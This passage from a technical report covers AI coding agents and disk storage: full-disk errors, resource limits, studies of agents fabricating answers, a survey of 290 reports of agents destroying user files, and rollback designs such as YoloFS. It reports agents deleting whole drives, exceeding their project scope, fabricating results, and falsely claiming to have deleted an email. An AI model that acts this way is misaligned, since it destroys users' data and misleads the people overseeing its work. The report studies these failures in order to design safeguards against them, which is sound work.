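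The team did not measure disk use, but its results suggest that average use is a poor basis for sizing a volume. In the earlier example of fifty agents on one server, each agent usually needed 2 GB and peaked at 20 GB, a ratio of 10. If disk use peaked as sharply as memory did in these tests, each agent would need about 31 GB. Fifty fixed partitions would then take up 1,540 GB, though the agents would usually use only about 100 GB in total.

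Disk use also accumulates across commands, because files remain until something deletes them, whereas the system reclaims a command's memory when the command exits. If an agent retries a build ten times and each attempt leaves 2 GB in a new folder, it needs 20 GB, so a volume sized from one successful run would be too small.

### Telling an agent about its limit

The same team proposes telling agents about resource limits so that they can adapt. Its prototype puts each shell command in a separate control group, a Linux feature that limits the resources of a set of processes. Before running a command, the agent can declare whether it expects the command to need a lot of memory or a little. If memory runs short, the kernel first slows or freezes low-priority commands. If the kernel still has to kill a command, the prototype adds a note to the error output with the command's peak memory use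 and a suggestion to try something smaller. The agent might then run only part of a test suite.

The team wants to avoid killing whole containers because starting up took 31% to 48% of total task time. A killed agent also loses the conversation it held in memory, and a second attempt may take a completely different path.

In a preliminary test, the team replayed the recorded memory use of three agent sessions at fifty times normal speed. Together the sessions needed about 1,233 MB, but only 1,100 MB was available. Without the prototype, the kernel killed one session. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority session took only 2.8% longer. The test shows that slowing commands down can work. Because it used recordings, it could not show whether a model changes its plans when it receives a note about a limit.

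Slowing a command down gives a person more time to react but doesn't free any disk space. A note to the model might be more useful. If an agent's 20 GB volume is full and 14 GB of that is old build output, a harness could include both facts in the error message and tell the model not to delete anything outside the project.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) distinguishes errors the agent can fix by changing its call from those it can't fix, such as a permission denial, where it should stop and tell the user. A full-disk error could be either kind, and the standard message is the same for both. The agent can fix the error if its own build output takes up the space, but not if other people's files do.

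### Five responses to a full disk

An agent whose write fails for lack of space has roughly five options. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test that fills an agent's disk and counts how often it chooses each one. The available evidence comes from a few user reports and from experiments with other errors.

| Response | Effect | Documented after a full-disk error? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and tell the user | The task is unfinished, but existing files are safe | Yes, in one user's transcript |
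| Delete its own files | Frees space, though it may have to rebuild some files | No clear case |
| Delete someone else's files | Frees space by destroying data | No clear case |
| Write to another filesystem | Uses up space outside the original boundary | No clear case |
| Report success anyway | The user has missing or incomplete files without knowing it | No clear case |

The one transcript, *Clearing Disk Space for Bash*, is on a personal website. In it, a coding agent, apparently Claude Code, had 101 MB of free disk space and then ran out. Even `:`, a shell command that does nothing, then returned an error. The agent told the user that it couldn't run anything and asked them to check the sizes of several folders, including caches and datasets. It guessed that logs had used up the space.

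The model may have stopped because it could no longer run commands. If a harness has to write a small file before it can run a command, a full disk also prevents the agent from deleting anything. Keeping the harness's files on another partition would let the agent free up space, but it could also delete the wrong files, so it is safer to also limit which paths it can delete from.

Sometimes the harness fails before the model can respond. In *Cursor-agent cli fails silently, when disk is full*, a user reports that Cursor's command-line agent did nothing and showed no error when the root partition was full. To reproduce the fault, the user suggests filling the disk by copying from `/dev/null`, but that would only create an empty file, so they presumably meant `/dev/zero`. Cursor's staff agreed that the program should show an error.

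In *Cursor IDE crash during agent work*, the editor crashed twice during long sessions and lost some edits. The user was connected to a remote machine, but the editor still depended on the local disk. That disk filled up, and Cursor could no longer create a temporary folder in /tmp.

### Cleaning up and writing elsewhere

An agent that can still run commands may try to free space. It can usually delete a project's build output safely, because a compiler can produce it again. Deleting files in /tmp is riskier, since another program or agent may be using them.

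Agents have deleted the wrong files during similar work, although not because a disk was full. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a developer who wanted a script to remove what agents had left in /tmp. Claude deleted the developer's own data while testing the script. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that, in a few cases, GPT-5.6 tried to point the home-directory setting to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. If agents run more clean-up commands when disks fill up, they will have more chances to make this kind of mistake.

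An agent can easily write files outside its partition, which is another reason to also limit the paths it can write to. Many programs put their temporary files wherever the `TMPDIR` variable points, and Cargo can send its build output to any folder. An agent with `sudo` could also enlarge its own logical volume if the disk has unused space.

Experiments with other errors suggest that agents often try another method when one fails. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents tasks that they could complete in more than one way. When a call failed with a "not found" error, the agents still gave the correct answer in 59% of runs. Retrying never worked for this error, so the agents generally had to get the data another way. Trying another method is useful in most tasks, but when one partition is full, it could lead an agent to fill a second.

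### False reports of success

Kaynar and colleagues mainly studied whether agents admit failure or make up an answer. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases, a local web server and a shell. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents gave the correct answer in 45.6%, failed honestly in 37.1% and fabricated an answer in 17.3%.

None of the nine types of fault was a full disk, but a full disk could have effects similar to four of them:

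| Fault in the experiment | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Similar effect of a full disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | A program saves half a file, and a later command reads it |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% | A file breaks off in the middle of a record |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | The kernel refuses a write |
| Command exits with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% | A build stops for lack of space |

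The agents were most likely to fabricate when they received incomplete data without an error. In one run, a file read returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the data was partial or malformed, the agents repeated the affected call at most once in 91% of runs, which suggests that they usually accepted the data as valid. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations and similarly found that bad data that caused no error was a bigger weakness than crashes.

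If a program ignores a partial write on a full disk, it can leave a shortened file. The agent gets no error when it opens that file, so its later answers may be wrong even if it responded honestly to the first full-disk error.

The experiment could miss another kind of false success. Kaynar and colleagues counted an answer that only said the results were in a file as an honest failure, because it stated no result. An agent that falsely claimed to have saved a report would therefore not count as fabricating. This may be one of the most common false claims when the disk is full.

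More capable models may fabricate less often. The experiment included two Llama 3.1 models, which are old and weak by current standards. But DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated in only 5.5% of runs overall, still did so in 27% of runs with partial data.

Agents also often fail to mention errors. *SecondChance* (2026) tested how agents recover from errors. In one set of runs, GPT-6.1 Sol told the user about the error 74% of the time when it worked without a plan, and no other model did so more than 6% of the time. Zhong and colleagues found that in 68% of the file-misuse reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it lied about what had happened. These percentages too come only from cases that users chose to report.

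In the live trial, someone asked Ash to delete a confidential email, but it had no tool for doing so. It reset its local email set-up instead and said that the secret was gone, although the owner could still see the message in the ProtonMail mailbox.

Kaynar and colleagues reduced fabrication by adding a monitor that combined a stronger model with code that compared the agent's answers with its tools' output. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. A harness could run similar checks for a full disk by recording every full-disk error and confirming that the files the model mentions exist and are complete. Checking free space at the end would not be enough, because a failed build may free space by deleting its temporary files as it exits, while a file truncated by the full disk remains.

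## User data destroyed by agents, and storage that can undo it

A limit on disk space cannot restore a file that an agent has deleted or overwritten. Zhong and colleagues conducted the first systematic study of such losses, gathering 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing their access to files.

### What the 290 reports contain

Most of the reports (205) are GitHub issues. The rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws. The reports together cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

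The researchers counted 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They analysed 100 reports by hand to settle their definitions. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers checked its labels against their own and reviewed the rest. The figures below cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each row leaves out reports that lacked the relevant information.

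| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote or overwrote 44%, deleted 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| What did it harm? | The project 58%, system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only in part 17%, not at all 23% |
| When did the user notice? | At once 83%, later 10%, never 8% |

In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user lost something for good. Few of these losses were related to free space. In one report, Anthropic's Cowork agent copied a folder of documents stored in iCloud, but the copies were empty placeholders. It then deleted the originals, and the user lost 110 legal documents.

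The study labels what an agent did only as write, delete or leak, with no separate category for filling a disk, so its percentages can't be used to compare how common full disks and deletions are. At least three of the 290 reports, though, are about files piling up. In one, a helper agent in Claude Code repeatedly answered "yes" to a prompt and produced an 851 GB output file. In another, the part of Claude Code that collects output began to read its own file in a loop and wrote 696 GB in 23 minutes, or about 500 MB per second, which would fill a 20 GB volume in 40 seconds. The third describes small temporary files that accumulated at more than 500 a day.

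### How much a protected system partition could prevent

A protected system partition could have prevented at most the 15% of cases that harmed system files, or about 31 cases even if the scope of all 207 were known. The partition would also have to be read-only for the agent, because an agent that can write to a separate system partition can damage it just as easily.

The real figure is probably lower because some agents had administrator rights, which allow an agent to make a read-only partition writable again. One report describes Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, trying to delete Apple's developer tools with `sudo` when a file was missing from them. A legitimate repair would also have needed to write there.

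A stricter layout would put the project on its own partition and stop the agent from writing anywhere else. That could also have prevented harm to the user's other files, which raises the maximum share of preventable cases to 29%. Protecting secrets requires a rule that controls what the agent can read. The remaining 58% of cases are inside the project, where the agent must be able to write to do any work.

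Like the bug reports about full disks, these shares reflect only what people chose to report. Some reports came from security researchers and describe attacks that may never have happened to an ordinary user. Few reports involve agents other than coding agents.

The 15% figure may also understate the value of protecting the system. Most agents run under an ordinary account, which on most machines can't change system files. When the operating system refuses a deletion, there is no loss to report, so the 15% includes only losses that this protection didn't prevent. Without it, the share would surely have been higher.

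### The D: drive

The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) describes how a photographer and graphic designer in Greece lost the contents of his D: drive in late 2025. The man, who asked to be known as Tassos M, was not a professional developer. He was using Google's newly launched agent platform, Antigravity, to build a program that would sort his photographs by rating, and he had turned on Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without asking. When the agent tried to clear the project's cache, a folder of temporary files, it deleted everything on the drive.

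According to one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues list, the command was `rmdir /s /q`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation or moving anything to the Recycle Bin. A mistake in handling quotation marks made it apply to the top of the drive. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* adds that the agent suggested recovery software, but Tassos couldn't get the files back. He had copies of most of them on another drive. Google told The Register that it was investigating.

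The Register described D: as a separate partition, and Windows is normally on C:. Nobody states outright that Windows survived, but both it and Antigravity seem to have kept working. After the deletion, Tassos asked the agent whether he had ever given it permission to delete everything, and it answered that he had not. He later made a video showing the agent's console.

If so, the partition confined the deletion to D: and protected the system, as partitions traditionally do, and only the user's data was lost. This fits the fourth prediction, that a storage boundary doesn't protect data on the agent's own side from deletion.

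In similar reports from the study, Cursor's agent wiped an F: drive because square brackets in a folder's name acted as wildcards. On another machine, it erased more than 350 GB from a D: drive, although the user had turned on Cursor's protections for deleting files and for files outside the project. OpenCode deleted every project folder on a K: drive while trying to remove a file called "nul", a reserved name in Windows.

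A user's post on Google's developer forum, *CRITICAL BUG*, reports that Antigravity wiped the C: drive of a Windows 11 laptop on 21 July 2026, destroying both system and user data. If the documents had been on a separate D: drive, a deletion that began at the top of C: would probably have missed them. A separate partition can therefore protect the user's files too, but only from mistakes made on another partition.

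Linux offers less of this accidental protection. A partition mounted at /home is part of the same directory tree as the rest of the system, so a recursive deletion that starts above /home continues into it unless the command includes an option such as `--one-file-system`. Windows has gaps as well. In one report, Claude Code was deleting old copies of a project when it followed junctions (links from one folder to another) into the user's profile folders and deleted those too.

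### Which side needs protecting

The traditional layout protects the operating system and allows damage to the user's partition. That works for a program that only fills a disk, but when an agent deletes files, losing the user's data is worse than losing the system, since reinstalling the system doesn't bring back the user's photographs.

The layout also leaves the agent in /home, among the files hardest to replace. To keep the old principle of separating a risky writer from the most important data, we have to put the boundary between the agent and the user's files.

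Git, the standard tool for keeping versions of code, offers some of that protection because it can restore any file the user has committed to its history. It doesn't cover work since the last commit, files outside the project or anything the user has told it to ignore. It also stores the history in a folder inside the project, where an agent can delete it. In one of the reports, Claude Code ran a deletion from the wrong folder and destroyed the history, including more than 76 commits that existed nowhere else.

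Filesystems such as ZFS and Btrfs can take snapshots, which preserve files as they were at a given moment. When Gemini CLI deleted one user's backup of a Git history, only a ZFS snapshot could restore it. Zhong and colleagues object that such snapshots don't fit the way people use agents. A snapshot mixes the agent's changes with those the user made at the same time, so restoring it may discard the user's work. A user whose disk uses ext4 would also have to move everything to a new filesystem first.

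### How YoloFS stages changes

The researchers' own solution is YoloFS, named after the "YOLO mode" in which people let agents run unchecked. The agent can change or delete anything in its view of the disk, but the real files stay the same until the user accepts the changes. Keeping changes separate like this is called staging.

YoloFS is a Linux filesystem that sits between the agent's commands and the ordinary filesystem underneath, which the researchers call the base. A helper program starts each command with YoloFS as its root directory, so the command has no other route to the files. YoloFS then keeps track of changes in three places:

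- The file store is a single directory in the base filesystem. It holds the contents of every file the agent has created or changed, each under a number instead of a name.
- The override tree, kept in memory, records where each changed path now leads: to a numbered file in the store, to a file in the base, or to nothing at all if the agent has deleted it. Any path that isn't in the tree leads to the base as usual.
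- The journal is a list of every change to the tree, in order. Each entry also notes where the path led before.

Zhong and colleagues give an example with six requests to the filesystem. A real folder `a` holds the files `x`, `y` and `z`.

| Request | Effect on the override tree | Journal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open `a/x` and empty it | `a/x` leads to staged file 1 | One entry |
| 2. Write to it | None, because the text goes into staged file 1 | No entry |
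| 3. Delete `a/y` | `a/y` leads to nothing | One entry |
| 4. Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | `a/y` leads to staged file 1, and `a/x` to nothing | One entry |
| 5. Create a folder `c` | `c` leads to staged folder 2 | One entry |
| 6. Move `a` to `c/b` | `c/b` leads to the real folder `a`, and `a` to nothing | One entry |

The agent now sees a folder `c/b` with two files in it: `y`, which has the new text, and `z`. On the real disk, `a` and its three original files are unchanged. To prepare a review, the helper program replays the journal and compares the result with the base. It reports that the agent moved `a` to `c/b`, deleted `x` and changed `y`.

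The user, but not the agent, can then commit the changes, which applies them to the real files, or abort, which discards the staged files and the journal. The user can also leave everything staged and decide later.

As the sixth request shows, the tree is useful because moving a folder of any size only changes where two paths lead. OverlayFS, the standard Linux filesystem for layering changes over files, would usually have to copy a whole file just to rename it.

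### Snapshots and permission on demand

With staging alone, the user could accept or reject the whole session but couldn't undo one bad command. YoloFS therefore adds a marker to the journal after each command. If the agent later opens a staged file for writing, YoloFS creates a new copy and keeps the old one. The agent sees a list of what the last command changed and can go back to any earlier marker.

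Going back to an earlier state doesn't erase anything. YoloFS adds another marker, works out which parts of the journal lead to that state, and rebuilds the tree from them. If the agent goes back by mistake, it can return to the state it abandoned, and the user can later inspect what went wrong.

None of this helps with a leaked secret, because a program that has read a password can't unread it. YoloFS has a permission system for files that contain secrets, with five possible settings for each path: allow, read-only, deny, ask before any access, or ask before writing. A folder's setting applies to everything inside it except files and subfolders that have their own settings.

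Suppose the malicious build script from the first section tries to read Ana's login key. YoloFS pauses the script and tells her which file it is trying to open. She can refuse once or permanently. If she doesn't answer within a time limit, YoloFS refuses, so an agent working overnight doesn't get stuck. Her decision applies to the file, whichever command tries to open it. In 77 of the 290 reports, by contrast, a harness protected a file from its built-in tools but an agent could still reach it through the shell.

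### Tests with hidden damage and routine tasks

To test the design, the researchers built eleven small projects in which an ordinary-looking command also did damage. In one, a script described as tidying the code deleted its documentation, and in another, a command for checking code deleted source files. Some of the scripts were easy to read, but others hid the harmful code behind several layers of scripts or in a compiled program. The researchers did not tell the agents to look for harmful commands.

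In a second test of 112 routine tasks, the researchers counted how often the agent had to wait for the user. Each task had one operation, such as copying or deleting a file inside or outside the project.

| Harness | Eleven tasks with hidden damage | Success on 112 routine tasks | Requests to the user per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Agent undid the damage in 8, left 3 for the user's review | 99% | 0.4 |
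| Claude Code | Damage in 10, asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Asked the user in all 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | Damage in 10, asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | Damage in 9, failed to run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

With YoloFS, the real files were unharmed in all eleven tasks. The agent undid the changes in eight tasks and accepted them in the other three because they seemed to fit the task. In one of the eight, it saw that a code checker had deleted two files, reasoned that this was unusual for such a tool, and undid the deletion. In one of the three, a script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be a normal part of publishing a program.

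Those three cases depend on the user's review, and the study's findings are reason to doubt that people review carefully. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had approved everything in advance, often because constant questions had worn them out. YoloFS replaces many small questions with one large review at the end. That review is easy for the test projects, which had 10 to 41 lines of code, but a real session can be much larger. When the researchers used YoloFS for work on the Linux kernel, the final commit included more than 100,000 files, and a user may simply accept a list that long.

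The tests also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and much stronger models have come out since. A stronger model might notice all eleven problems, or read the scripts first and never run them. On the routine tasks, YoloFS asked the user at least as often as Codex did, but it showed a file name where Codex showed a command, in one case 330 characters long. The test program always chose "allow", so the experiment measured how often people would have to answer, not whether they would answer well.

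### Other ways to roll back

OverlayFS can also keep an agent's changes separate from the real files. It stores them in a writable layer, like the one Docker uses, and discarding that layer undoes all the changes at once. Undoing single commands requires freezing the layer after each command and adding another on top. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, this failed at about 50 snapshots because the list of layers became too long for the kernel to accept. YoloFS continued past that point without slowing down.

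*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, a filesystem that lets an agent open several branches of the same files, try a different solution in each and keep the first that succeeds. BranchFS creates a branch in the same short time regardless of project size, and it doesn't need administrator rights. But it runs outside the kernel, which makes it slower. In the YoloFS tests, writes and cached reads were 62% to 93% slower on BranchFS than on plain ext4. OverlayFS was 12% to 23% slower than ext4, and YoloFS was within 2% of it.

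*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) is designed to let agents explore many solutions to a programming problem and return to any earlier point, which requires restoring the running programs as well as the files. If only the files are restored, a program may still hold contents in memory that no longer exist on disk. The researchers found that one step changes about 0.005% of the data on disk and 12% of a program's memory, so DeltaBox saves only what has changed.

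DeltaBox took an average of 10.83 milliseconds to save a state, while the agent was waiting for the model anyway, and 1.86 milliseconds to restore one. E2B, a commercial sandbox that saves whole virtual machines, took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore. DeltaBox covers only the task's folder inside a sandbox, so it would suit a company that runs agents on copies of its code but would not protect Tassos's photographs.

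A simpler design borrows the idea of a transaction from databases, where a group of changes takes effect either completely or not at all. The sandbox in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) runs harmless commands at once, blocks known destructive ones, and copies the whole workspace before running any others. If one of those other commands fails, the sandbox restores the copy. In 20 attempts of each kind, it blocked every destructive command and reversed every failed one.

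Yan's sandbox treats a command as "failed", and restores the copy, only if the command reports an error. A deletion that works as written reports success, so the sandbox would discard the copy needed to undo it. The command that emptied the D: drive presumably reported success, and so would most of the scripts in the YoloFS tests.

A list of forbidden commands is no substitute for storage that can undo damage. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which an automated tool found ways around 69% to 98.6% of them, depending on the kind of bypass. Rashidi also notes that no isolation researchers have tested their own defences against such bypasses.

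Some products already take snapshots. OpenCode attempts one before and after each step of the model, but only in projects that use Git, and only for files below the folder where the session started. If a snapshot fails, the agent continues without it. This approach is reasonable for undoing an unwanted edit, but it wouldn't have saved the projects on the K: drive that were outside the session's starting folder.

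All of these systems can undo only changes made on the machine itself. Yan notes that a snapshot can't recall a request that an agent has already sent to another computer, and suggests pairing each such action with one that reverses it, such as shutting down a rented server. *Cordon* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) holds back external actions along with file changes, and releases or cancels them together. This works for an email but not for a web search, because the agent needs the search results before it can continue.

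### Undo needs disk space

These methods all protect old data by keeping it, so each has to be tested against the first prediction, that the system survives if the agent's storage has its own reserved capacity. YoloFS doesn't reserve that capacity. Its file store is an ordinary directory in the base filesystem, and Zhong and colleagues describe no limit on how much it can hold.

If Ana's agent runs `cat /dev/zero > /home/ana/fill` under YoloFS, the zeros go into a numbered file in the store. Nothing appears in her real home folder, but the zeros still take up disk space. When the base filesystem runs out of space, her own programs fail too, even though she hasn't accepted any changes. The result may be worse on a machine with several partitions. If the store were on the root partition, an agent that wrote only to a project in /home would take up space on the partition that the old layout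 was meant to protect.

YoloFS makes the clean-up easier because Ana can abort the session and get all the space back at once, without searching for hidden caches as Joris and Campbell did. But she has to be there to do it, since the agent isn't allowed to abort.

The agent can't free much space by deleting files, either. When it deletes one of Ana's real files, YoloFS only records the deletion, and the file keeps its blocks until she commits. Old versions of staged files also stay in the store so that they can be restored. After a "no space left on device" error, the agent might delete 14 GB of build output, try again and get the same error. It could then conclude that it hasn't deleted enough and delete more. Staging would let Ana reverse those further deletions, but they wouldn't free much space either.

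Old versions can take up far more space than the current files. YoloFS copies a file into the store when the agent first opens it for writing, and copies it again if the agent changes it after a later snapshot. The store therefore needs roughly

space = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ

where s is the size of each file the agent changes and v is the number of versions. Suppose an agent works on a 2 GB database and ten of its commands each change a few rows. With a snapshot after each command, the store holds ten versions, or 20 GB. A build that rewrites 6 GB of output ten times would take 60 GB. Without snapshots the same two jobs would need 2 GB and 6 GB.

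A filesystem that lets two files share the blocks they have in common can reduce the space needed to store edits. Dong and colleagues use this feature, called reflink, in XFS. A small edit then takes up only the 4 KB blocks that changed, while on ext4 it duplicates the whole file. YoloFS is designed to work without reflink so that people can use it on the disks they already have.

Memory can run out in the same way. DeltaBox keeps a frozen copy of the agent's program for each saved state. Dong and colleagues found that without a limit on these copies, memory use grew to 4.7 times its starting level within 28 states and kept growing until the virtual machine ran out. They therefore capped the number of copies and deleted states that the search could no longer return to.

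Yan's sandbox discards each copy once the command succeeds, so old versions don't pile up, but it needs enough time and free space to duplicate the entire workspace. Copying 250 MB took most of the 1.82 seconds that the sandbox added to a 4.69-second installation. That is a 39% slowdown, although the paper gives 14.5%. At the same speed, copying a 20 GB project would take about two and a half minutes and 20 GB of free space before every risky command.

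### When Cursor's snapshots filled the disk

An undo store without a limit can take up hundreds of gigabytes, as some Cursor users found in March 2026. Cursor saves snapshots of a project so that users can return to an earlier point in a session. In the forum discussion *pack eating up disk space*, one user counted 122 GB of snapshot files for a single project after about three days. Another found 378 GB in the snapshot folder, and a third said that Cursor had used up 300 GB and crashed the system.

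A member of Cursor's staff confirmed that the snapshot system had no limit on disk use and advised people to delete the snapshot folder. But one user watched the folder grow back at nearly 1 GB a second, and another set up a script to empty it every four hours. Several users saw it grow with no project open and no agent running. Ordinary editing can't explain the amounts, so a fault must have been creating the files. Going back to an older version of Cursor stopped the growth.

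Staff later announced that an update had added a disk limit for snapshot files. The fault and the missing limit were separate problems. With a limit of 5 GB, the level at which one user wanted a warning, the same fault would have used 5 GB and then either stopped or started replacing old snapshots. The user would have lost some ability to undo changes but could still have used the computer.

### A capacity limit for undo

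The old partition design is useful here for confining the undo store. If the store has its own partition, a runaway command can fill it without using up the space that the system and Ana's own programs need. Committing would then be slower, because the staged files would have to move from one filesystem to another, and /home would need room for them. A project quota on the store's directory would also limit its size. Neither the partition nor the quota would limit what the harness writes, because it runs outside YoloFS and puts its logs and temporary files straight on the disk.

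Someone also has to decide what happens when the store is full. Much as with a full audit log, the system can either stop the writer or delete the oldest records and continue. The safer choice depends on where the user's originals are.

With YoloFS they are still in the base filesystem. Deleting old snapshots from the store would only stop the agent from going back to the middle of its own session, and Ana could still reject everything at the end. Dropping the oldest versions automatically would be reasonable if nothing in the current state depends on them. DeltaBox already makes a similar check before it deletes a saved state.

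A system like Cursor's is different, because the agent changes the real files and the snapshot may hold the only copy of what was there before. If the system deletes the oldest snapshot first, the user loses the state from before the agent began, which is the one they are most likely to want. It would be better to pause the agent when the store is full, or to keep the first snapshot and delete some of the later ones.

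In either design, the error message should say which limit the agent has reached and that deleting files won't free any space. Otherwise the model will probably start deleting files, as a person would when a disk is full.
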